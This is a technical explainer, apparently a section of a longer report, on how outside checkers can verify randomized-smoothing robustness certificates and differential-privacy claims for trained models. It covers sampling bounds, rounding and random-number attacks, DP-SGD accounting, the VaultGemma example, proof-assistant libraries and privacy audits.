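The usual choice for step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the class gets $k$ of the $n$ votes, the limit is the value of $p$ at which getting $k$ or more votes has probability $\alpha$. When all $n$ votes agree, that probability is $p^n$, so $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$. The table shows the radius for unanimous votes with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

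| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.841 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

These are the largest radii that each number of samples can certify, even for a network that always gives the same answer. Dissenting votes reduce the radius much more than a small sample does. If 90,000 of 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

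A larger $\sigma$ raises the ceiling on the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified 500 test images using 100,000 noisy samples per image. The table gives the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified at each radius. At radius 0, this share is the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

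| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The first row drops to zero at radius 2 because even unanimous votes can certify a radius of only 1.91. For scale, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

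The deployed classifier also has to estimate the vote, but it needs fewer samples because it only has to identify the winner. With 100 noisy copies per image, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images to keep the chance of returning the wrong winner below 0.1%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an input to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate rules out a wrong answer (up to the failure probability), but the classifier may refuse to answer.

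### What an outside checker has to do

Vote counts supplied by the provider are not proof, because the provider could have made them up. The provider can make the counts reproducible by also supplying the seed, the number from which a program generates its noise. But the provider may have tried many seeds and kept the one that gave the best counts.

Suppose a class has $p = 0.8$, which justifies a radius of 0.42 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Forty votes will all go to that class about once in 7,500 attempts. The provider can abandon each attempt at the first dissenting vote, which comes after about five runs of the network, so finding a seed that seems to prove a radius of 0.5 would usually take fewer than 40,000 runs. Searching for a lucky seed helps less when the sample is large, but a provider who knows the seed in advance can also train the network to do well on the exact noisy copies that seed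 generates.

The checker therefore has to draw its own noise after the provider has fixed the weights. If several parties want to reach the same result, they can derive the noise from a public random value that nobody could have predicted when the provider committed to the weights. (Private training can use randomness that both sides generate jointly.)

With a Farkas vector, the provider does the hard work and the checker only adds up inequalities. With smoothing, the checker must run the network itself, but confirming a modest radius takes far fewer samples than finding the largest one. A radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires $p$ to be at least 0.8413. If $p$ were lower, 40 votes would all agree with probability less than 0.001. The checker can therefore accept the claim after 40 unanimous votes, with the same confidence that the provider had after 100,000.

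This test often rejects true claims. With $p = 0.99$, at least one of the 40 votes goes the wrong way about a third of the time. The checker can't repeat the test until it passes, because every new attempt adds another 0.001 chance of accepting a false claim. One solution is to plan a larger test from the start. With 100 samples and up to five dissenting votes allowed, the chance of accepting a false claim is still below 0.001, and a class with $p = 0.99$ passes more than 99.9% of the time.

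The checker can also keep sampling until the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) does this with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every stage of the sampling simultaneously. In one version, the checker looks at the votes only after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on. It uses a failure probability of $\alpha / (k(k+1))$ at the $k$-th look, and these add up to at most $\alpha$ however long it continues. For the radius of 0.5, this checker could accept after 64 unanimous votes, or after 128 votes with up to four dissenting. In the best case it needs 64 samples rather than 40, but it keeps the votes already cast if it has to continue.

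Voráček also tightens the Clopper–Pearson limit by adding a random draw $W$ between 0 and 1. For unanimous votes the limit becomes $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$, which is never lower than before. The checker has to draw $W$ as well as the noise, because a provider who chose $W$ could set it to 0.001 or less, which raises the limit to 1 and the radius to infinity.

The checker needs only the network's answers, so it could in principle work over the internet without seeing the weights. But the theorem requires each answer to depend only on the noisy input in that query. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. A remote provider could similarly change its answers when it detects a burst of noisy copies of the same image. Even a buyer who has the weights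 should test the network in the way it will run, because backdoors like those of Szász and colleagues can depend on the batch size.

### Many inputs

A failure probability of 0.001 applies to one input. If a provider certifies 10,000 inputs, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average, with no way to know which. To keep the chance of any error among 1,000 inputs to at most 0.001, the checker can use a failure probability of one in a million for each input. At radius 0.5, this raises the number of unanimous votes needed from 40 to 80.

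*LipNeXt* (2026), which trains networks for deterministic Lipschitz certificates, argues that an error rate $\alpha$ of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes many more samples. The objection to the error rate is fair where a guarantee has to be absolute. The objection about samples is weaker, because the number of unanimous votes needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues also found that the share of images certified with 100,000 samples was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

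Individual errors matter less for a claim about a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues prove a formula that turns the measured share of certified images into a lower limit on the true share. If 49% of 500 images are correct and certified with $\alpha = 0.001$, the true share is at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. The formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, so the checker must draw new noise for every image. If the checker reuses one set of noise, each certificate is no more likely to be wrong, but many could be wrong together.

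### False certificates from rounding

Smoothing avoids much of the rounding problem that affects deterministic certificates, because the theorem holds for any base network, including one that rounds, and the checker samples the network as it actually runs. It does not avoid rounding errors that occur when the computer adds the noise.

Voráček and Hein show this with a one-line, single-input classifier. It subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the original input. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the classifier returns 1 for essentially every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0. With 100,000 samples and $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, although 0 is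 only 0.82 away.

The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, so that the votes at one input constrain the votes at the other. Rounding can reduce this overlap because the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input it came from. The effect grows with the number of pixels. For a typical small colour photograph, Voráček and Hein could find a second image that differed by at most 2/255 in any pixel value, yet a noisy copy of the first had only about a $2 \times 10^{-7}$ chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

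A dishonest provider could use this to fake a test result. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that correctly classifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with a certified radius of 3, even though every image has a counterexample within distance 1. The provider could use this classifier near the known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else. The certificates would look excellent, and the model would behave normally on new images.

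The repair is to avoid adding floating-point noise. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smoothed classifier can round every noisy image to whole numbers before passing it to the network. Software can calculate the probability of each rounded value to any precision from the Gaussian formula. The checker then draws a 64-bit whole number from fair coin flips and looks up the corresponding pixel value in a table. The chance of any wrong pixel in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is less than 0.000004. On the one-line classifier, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which doesn't reach the counterexample.

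On real networks, the repair hardly changes the results. At radius 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the repaired method certified 60.0% of the tested CIFAR-10 images, compared with 60.2% before the repair. The time it takes depends on whether the checker reuses the noise.

| Time per image (s) | Standard | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
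| ImageNet, 10,000 samples | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Most of the extra time in the last column comes from an unoptimized sampler, which Voráček and Hein regard as an implementation issue.

### Bad random numbers

The repair assumes that the coin flips are fair. Programs usually get them from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a seed into numbers that look random. Somebody who controls the generator can change the certificates.

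If the noise in the toy example had a standard deviation of 0.25 while the checker's formula used 0.5, the input $x = 0.4$ would get a certified radius of 1.2, twice the true radius. A change this crude is easy to detect by measuring the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes a subtler attack that alters one bit in every 64 inside the random number generator. The attack caused robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed NIST's standard randomness tests.

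The attack targeted PCG64, the default generator in the numerical computing library NumPy. PyTorch uses Philox, whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster. A buyer therefore doesn't have good enough reason to trust the noise just because it comes from the provider's software or passes a randomness test. A safer checker would use its own cryptographic generator and include it in the trusted base.

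### Results on images and text

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for smoothing two base networks on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$. The first is a ResNet-50, the type Cohen and colleagues used. The second is a vision transformer that receives each noisy image after another network has removed much of the noise. The table gives the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified, with LipNeXt's largest model as a deterministic comparison.

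| Method | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50, 2,000 samples | 56.1% | 53.6% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| Smoothing, vision transformer, 10,000 samples | – | 55.2% | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | – | – | – |

Smoothing certifies more images, even at a larger radius, but LipNeXt needs only one run of the network and has no failure probability.

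Smoothing also works for text if the noise consists of random edits to the words. Lee and colleagues showed that for inputs made of discrete symbols, the theorem needs a different formula for the radius, but the argument about the worst network is similar. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested smoothing on the language model RoBERTa, trained to sort news articles into four topics. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 84.7% of articles when an attacker could insert one token (a word or part of a word), 60.3% with three tokens, and 14.5% with five.

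*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. The share of predictions that survived simulated attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified share. The paper attributes this gap to a conservative confidence limit computed from only 200 samples. Part of the gap must also come from how the shares are calculated, because the survival share excludes inputs that the model got wrong before any attack, while the certified share counts them as failures.

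Both uses are classification tasks with a fixed list of answers. A chatbot's free-form replies rarely repeat word for word, so a simple majority vote would have no winner.

### Cutting the cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. Several methods besides stopping early can reduce this time.

For some kinds of noise, there are few enough possible noisy copies to try them all. This gives the exact $p$, with no failure probability and no random seed to manipulate. The method can certify robustness to changes whose total across all pixels is limited, but it doesn't work with the Gaussian noise used above.

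*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network and speeds up certification almost tenfold. A buyer who distrusts the provider should be careful with this approach, because whoever chooses the weights may be able to make the network behave very differently from its approximation. For such a buyer, the certificate would also need a proven bound on the approximation error.

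Other methods give a guarantee that holds on average over inputs, not for each individual input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) presents a method that returns a set of possible classes containing the right one with a chosen probability, even after an attack. It needs about 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, while earlier methods needed about 10,000.

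The proxy certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues propose need the fewest samples at deployment. They approve a prediction if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input is above a threshold. To set the threshold, someone first runs full smoothing on 200 to 500 typical inputs, then chooses a value high enough that the proxy rarely approves the inputs that fail the full certificate.

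How rarely depends on the radius. To keep false approvals below 5% when an attacker can move every input by $r$, the rate on the unattacked noisy inputs has to stay below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. As a precaution, the method adds one imaginary false approval to the count, so with 500 inputs the estimated rate can never be below 0.2%. The basic version therefore can't certify anything at radius 0.75. A version that uses many noisy copies to set the threshold can certify inputs at that radius, and it still needs only one copy for each later check.

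On ImageNet, the proxy reduced the share of images that were classified correctly and certified from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. Checking the certificate takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, but choosing the class still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. A buyer who uses the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input needs 829 runs on average and can certify about as many images as with full smoothing.

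The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. At radius 0.5 the proxy approved 29% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. The guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling those used to set the threshold, and it can fail for a particular class. An attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to alter them, can concentrate on the kinds the proxy gets wrong most often.

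## Privacy accounting: recomputing a claimed privacy loss

A privacy accountant is a program that takes the settings of a differentially private training run and calculates the resulting (ε, δ). The mathematics is public, so a buyer who has the settings can repeat the calculation in seconds. The calculation can't show whether the provider used those settings, or whether the training code did what the formula assumes.

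### One step of DP-SGD

Most private training uses DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Like ordinary training, it works from gradients. An example's gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly increase the error on that example, so training moves the weights the opposite way. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can affect this movement:

1. **Sample a batch.** Include each record independently with probability $q$, the sampling rate.
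2. **Clip.** Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each sampled record. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** Divide the noisy sum by a batch size and move the weights by a small multiple of the result.

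With $C = 1$, for example, the gradient $(3, 4)$ has length 5, and clipping turns it into $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding or removing any one record can therefore change the sum by at most $C$. The noise is $\sigma$ times as large as this maximum change, so the privacy of a step depends on $\sigma$ and $q$ but not on $C$.

The update in step 4 causes no further privacy loss if it uses only the noisy sum and public numbers. This follows from the post-processing rule, which is that further calculations on a private result can't reveal more about the data unless they use the data again.

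### Rényi accounting

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of a procedure's output on two neighbouring datasets. Their Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence measures how much more likely a procedure's outputs are under one dataset than under another. Higher orders give more weight to the outputs that reveal the most. A procedure has Rényi loss $\rho$ at order $\alpha$ if the divergence of that order is at most $\rho$ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions.

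Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, gives the three rules an accountant needs:

- **Gaussian noise.** A DP-SGD step that uses every record has loss $\rho = \alpha / (2\sigma^2)$.
- **Composition.** Losses at the same order add up, even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Conversion.** A total loss of $\rho$ at order $\alpha$ implies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with
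$$\varepsilon = \rho + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Take a run with noise multiplier 20, 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, in which every step uses every record. The total loss is $100\alpha/800 = \alpha/8$, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{8} + \frac{11.51}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Order 5 gives 3.50 and order 20 gives 3.11. The lowest value, about 2.52, is at order 10.6. Every order gives a true bound, though a bad choice gives a looser one, as with the slopes in bound propagation. The provider can therefore search for the best order, and the checker only has to evaluate the formula at that order.

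### Numerical accountants

This run is simple enough to work out exactly. Averaging 100 noisy sums divides the noise by 10, so to an attacker the whole run is equivalent to a single step with noise multiplier 2. The exact relation between ε and δ is then

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac14 - 2\varepsilon\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\, \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac14 - 2\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian probability from the previous section. Different methods give very different figures for the same run:

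| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Add up each step's own ε and δ | about 21.5 |
| Rényi, with the conversion above | 2.52 |
| Rényi, with a tighter conversion that Sato also proves | 2.17 |
| Exact | 1.99 |

All four figures are valid, but the looser methods make the provider add more noise than necessary to reach a target.

Most real runs have no exact formula, so newer accountants compute ε numerically. They track the privacy loss of an output, which is the logarithm of $P(x)/Q(x)$. They compute the whole distribution of this loss for one step, combine that distribution across all steps, and calculate ε from the result. A Rényi accountant loses some precision because it keeps only one number per order. The numerical accountant must store the distribution on a grid, and it stays sound if it rounds every loss up.

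### How sampling lowers the loss

If a record has only a small chance of being in each batch, most steps reveal nothing about it. For whole-number orders, the Rényi loss of a step with sampling rate $q$ is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_{k=0}^{\alpha} \binom{\alpha}{k} (1-q)^{\alpha - k} q^k \, e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

At order 2 this simplifies to $\log\left(1 + q^2 (e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)\right)$. For small $q$ the loss per step is roughly proportional to $q^2$, so halving the sampling rate cuts it to about a quarter. In the example, a sampling rate of 0.1 reduces ε from 2.52 to about 0.24. The batches are also a tenth of the size, so the same noise distorts each update more.

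This benefit exists only if nobody knows which batches a record was in, so the provider can't publish the random seed that chose the batches. Publishing the seed for the noise would be worse, since anyone could then subtract the noise.

### What the provider ships

A buyer can recompute ε only if the provider states the sampling rate, the noise multiplier, the number of steps, δ, and the definition of neighbouring datasets. That definition can change ε a lot. If neighbours differ by replacing one record with another, the sum can change by $2C$ instead of $C$, and ε for the 100-step example without sampling rises from 2.52 to 5.30.

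Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and open weights, is a good example of a published claim. The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives these details:

| Item | Published value |
|---|---|
| Claim | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What it protects | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbouring datasets | One sequence zeroed out |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.6143481 |
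| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Accountant | Numerical, from Google's open-source library |
| Sampling rate | Not stated |

The missing sampling rate is the expected batch size divided by the number of sequences, which the report also omits. The report says the training data had 13 trillion tokens. If those filled about 12.7 billion sequences, the sampling rate was about 0.000041 and ε is roughly 1.7, which is within the claim. A rate of 0.000055 would raise ε to about 2.0. The claim is plausible, but a buyer would need either the sampling rate or the number of sequences from Google to confirm the calculation.

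The guarantee covers single sequences, so it is weaker for a person whose text appears in many of them. Training with this guarantee also made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8 for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. But the team found no memorized text when they prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples, whereas every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some.

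A coding error can make even an honest statement of the settings false. VaultGemma's training builds each update from 64 partial sums and adds part of the noise to each one. The standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of parts, because the parts are independent, so each part needs an eighth of the total standard deviation. A programmer who divided by 64 instead would add only an eighth of the intended noise, and the accountant would still compute the same ε. Nothing suggests that Google made this mistake, but ruling it out requires evidence about the training run, such as a cryptographic proof that the provider carried out the stated steps.

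### Shuffled batches

A more common mismatch is in how the provider chooses batches. The formula above assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has an independent chance of joining each batch. Ordinary training software instead shuffles the data, which *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) defines as putting the records in a random order and cutting the list into batches of equal size.

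*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers commonly shuffle the training data but calculate ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. It proves that the two methods can provide substantially different levels of privacy.

To see why, suppose a run makes one pass through the data in 1,000 batches. With Poisson sampling at a rate of 1/1,000, a record has a 37% chance of never being used ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), whereas shuffling uses every record exactly once. If the noise is too weak to hide a record in a batch that contains it, only Poisson sampling gives the record any protection, which is the 37% chance that it was never used.

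*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to runs with several passes through the data. But nobody has an equally precise formula for shuffling, whose privacy guarantees are not yet fully understood (*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, 2024).

A buyer who learns that the batches were shuffled can still get a safe bound by ignoring the benefit of sampling and counting passes instead of steps. Each record affects one batch per pass, so each pass adds at most $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ to the Rényi privacy loss. This assumes that neighbouring datasets have the same size, as they do when one record is zeroed out. In the example with a sampling rate of 0.1, 100 steps amount to 10 passes, so the safe bound is ε = 0.77, about three times the 0.24 that the Poisson formula gives.

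Developers shuffle because it is faster and simpler than Poisson sampling. Poisson batches vary in size, which slows down hardware built for fixed sizes. *Scalable DP-SGD* addresses this with truncated Poisson sampling, which pads small batches with blanks and cuts large ones down. VaultGemma uses this method, and the padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

The report's hardware details imply that each VaultGemma batch had room for 524,288 sequences. This is almost nine standard deviations above the expected size, so a batch would practically never need cutting, and the effect on δ is negligible. Large-scale training can therefore match the formula, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) says that many large implementations instead favour shuffling for efficiency.

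### The dispute over the divisor

Step 4 of DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by a batch size, and the usual analysis ignores this division. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) argues that ignoring it is a mistake and that the true privacy loss can exceed the reported one.

Suppose one dataset has four records and its neighbour has five, and every training step uses the whole dataset. The first run divides its noise by 4 and the second by 5, so the noise in the first run's output is 25% larger. One noisy number wouldn't reveal this, but each of a model's many weights gives the attacker another sample of the noise. With 100 weights, the two noise levels are already about three standard errors apart. An attacker who knows the gradients, as the definition of differential privacy allows, could usually tell which dataset the provider used.

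The argument doesn't apply when both runs divide by the same public constant, because the division is then post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Wang and colleagues treat equal divisors this way in one of their own proofs. The dispute is therefore about whether the divisor depends on the private data.

They traced the divisor through the versions of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. The table shows what the library does by default with Poisson sampling. $N$ is the number of records.

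| Divisor | Opacus versions | Is it the same for neighbouring datasets? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records actually sampled | 0.12–0.13 | No, it depends on the random batch |
| Expected batch size, $Nq$ | 0.14–0.15 | Only if neighbours have the same $N$ |
| $Nq$, rounded down | 1.0–1.5.4 | Yes if $N$ is the same, and usually if it isn't |

The second and third divisors are harmless if neighbours differ by zeroing out a record, as for VaultGemma, because $N$ doesn't change. If neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, $N$ is private and these divisors can reveal it. Dividing by the number of records actually sampled is harder to defend under any definition, because that number reveals information about who was in the batch.

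How much a divisor reveals depends on the size of the dataset. With 1.5 million weights, an attacker who could isolate the noise could measure its level to within about 0.06%. Adding one record to 60,000 changes $Nq$ by 0.0017%, which is far too little to detect in one step.

Rounding down usually hides the extra record completely, but occasionally makes it easier to detect. At a sampling rate of 0.005, going from 140,199 to 140,200 records moves the rounded figure from 700 to 701, a change of 0.14%, which the attacker could detect. At that rate, this happens for only one dataset size in 200, but a guarantee has to hold for every size.

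The experiments in the paper are narrower than its title suggests. Wang and colleagues tested single training steps on datasets of at most six records, where one record matters most. All four of the published methods they tested leaked more than the standard analysis allows. (An earlier audit by Cebere and colleagues had also found a gap in Opacus on small datasets, with a measured ε of about 2.5 against a calculated 1.2.)

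For large datasets, Wang and colleagues have only theoretical curves. These assume an attacker who also knows which records were in each batch, so, as they acknowledge, the curves show only that the standard guarantee might fail. They also note that a flaw in the analysis of one step leaves the figure for a whole run without a valid proof, but doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

The gap the paper found between the analysis and the code is real but easy to close. The provider can choose the divisor before looking at the data and list it with the other settings. This does not reduce accuracy, because changing a constant divisor has the same effect as changing the size of the update. Opacus also has an option that skips the division.

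### Machine-checked foundations

The accountant's formulas and the code that draws the noise can contain mistakes too. Two projects use proof assistants to reduce how much of this math and code must be trusted without proof.

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. It proves the composition rule, the privacy of Gaussian noise on whole numbers, and a conversion to (ε, δ). For Gaussian noise without sampling, it tracks a single number $\rho$ such that the Rényi loss at every order is at most $\alpha\rho$, and converts it using

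$$\varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \log(1/\delta)}.$$

In the 100-step example $\rho$ is 1/8, which gives 2.52 again.

SampCert also includes a proof that its noise sampler is correct. The last digits of floating-point noise can leak information, as in Voráček and Hein's attack on randomized smoothing, and this has caused serious privacy failures in practice. SampCert's sampler avoids the problem by using only whole numbers and exact fractions. It draws from a simpler distribution and keeps each draw with a probability chosen to produce the intended distribution. The Lean proof shows that the results follow that distribution exactly.

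Amazon Web Services uses this sampler, which in tests ran more than twice as fast as the standard implementation of the same algorithm. The buyer still has to trust how the Lean program is turned into running code. One method adds 57 lines of C++, and the one Amazon uses translates the program through Dafny into Python. Both assume that the operating system supplies truly random bytes. De Medeiros and colleagues have not proved that the running time reveals nothing about the noise.

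SampCert's verified queries are calculations such as histograms and averages. Sato's library, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, gets closer to machine learning. It works with real-valued Gaussian noise and proves the three rules used above, along with two tighter conversions. It also covers a version of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, but only with a rough bound on the benefit of sampling. If a step without sampling has loss $\rho$, the bound with sampling is

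$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log\left(1 - q + q\, e^{(\alpha - 1)\rho}\right).$$

For small losses, this bound falls in proportion to $q$, not $q^2$. In the example with a sampling rate of 0.1, the bound gives an ε of about 0.91, compared with 0.24 from the usual formula. A provider who relied only on machine-checked rules would therefore have to claim much weaker privacy or add more noise.

Sato explains why the tighter bound was hard to prove. The algorithm in the library adds noise to each sampled gradient, so an empty batch gets no noise. If one dataset is empty and its neighbour has one record, any noise in the output proves that the record was there, and the Rényi loss is infinite. DP-SGD as described above doesn't have this problem, because it adds noise once per batch even if the batch is empty. The Isabelle theorem is therefore about a slightly different algorithm from the one that providers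 run.

| Part of the argument | SampCert | Isabelle library |
|---|---|---|
| Composition and conversion to (ε, δ) | Proved | Proved |
| Privacy of Gaussian noise | Proved for whole numbers | Proved for real numbers |
| Benefit of sampling | Not covered | Rough bound only |
| Code that draws the noise | Proved, and in use | Not covered |
| DP-SGD | Not covered | Proved for a variant |

A fully automatic check is possible for much smaller programs. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a program and a claimed (ε, δ) and returns "private", "not private" or "unknown". It computes the probability of each output with a guaranteed limit on the numerical error. The program must have no loops and only finitely many inputs and outputs, which rules out training a neural network.

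Neither library verifies the numerical accountants that providers such as Google use for their published figures. A buyer can partly make up for this by recomputing ε with the Rényi formula, which is short enough to evaluate in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic. For VaultGemma, though, the formula would give an ε above 3 even at the lower of the two sampling rates considered earlier, so confirming the claimed 2.0 requires trusting a numerical accountant.

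## Showing that a training run really was private

Evidence that a provider used its stated privacy settings has to come from the training run itself. It can be a privacy audit, which attacks trained models to see how much they reveal about a record, or a zero-knowledge proof that the provider carried out each step of private training. Only the proof can serve as a certificate, because an audit can refute the provider's claim but not confirm it.

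### Attacking models to measure their privacy

To audit a training procedure, the auditor chooses one record and trains many models with it and many without it. An attack then guesses, for each model, whether the record was in the training data. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the record for which the attack guesses "yes", and FPR the share of the other models for which it wrongly guesses "yes". Differential privacy limits how far apart these two rates can be:

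$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \log\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The auditor can only estimate the rates, so the calculation uses a lower confidence limit for TPR and an upper one for FPR. If the resulting lower limit on ε is above the claimed ε, the claim is false.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this approach to expose a faulty implementation of a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. The implementation reached 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST digits with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30.

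The auditors took one digit, mislabelled it, put a checkerboard pattern in its corner and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. The attack guessed that a model had been trained with the image if the model's error on it was below a threshold. It made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives could have only about 216 true positives. After allowing for chance, the result implies that ε is above 2.79, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰.

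(They had chosen the image and the threshold using other models, which they then threw away. Randomized smoothing uses fresh noisy copies for the same reason.)

The cause was a mistake about the batch size, which was 4,096. Training code usually averages the error over a batch, so each example's gradient is already divided by the batch size. The code clipped these smaller gradients to the full limit, so one record could still change the result by that much. But it set the noise as if one record could change the result by only a 4,096th of the limit. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small, and the formula for ε could not reflect this.

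According to Tramèr and colleagues, training 1,000 models instead of 200,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and would take about 8 hours on one GPU. They also suggest a check that needs no attack. If one record can change a batch's gradient by at most $s$, the gradient of a batch of $B$ records can't be longer than $Bs$. In the faulty code, the gradient exceeded this limit.

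Mistakes with the batch size seem common, since Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that detects such mistakes at every privacy level tested, whereas an earlier method detected them only when the claimed ε was small.

### Auditing the code

An auditor with access to the source code can find many errors without running an attack. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and force every noisy step to return the same output both times. Only the inputs to the noisy steps should then differ between the runs, and by no more than the program declares.

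In one example, a function doubles a count and then adds noise, but declares that one record can change the doubled count by at most 1. With three records in one dataset and four in the other, the inputs to the noisy step are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the tool reports an error and its location. If the noisy steps are in doubt, the tool can sample each one separately, which takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program.

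Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 privacy violations. There may be more, because they stopped each audit at the first bug. A program that passes could still fail on a pair of datasets that nobody tried. Their tool is designed to catch careless developers, not dishonest ones, so a provider could show an auditor one program and train the model with another.

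### Why passing an audit proves little

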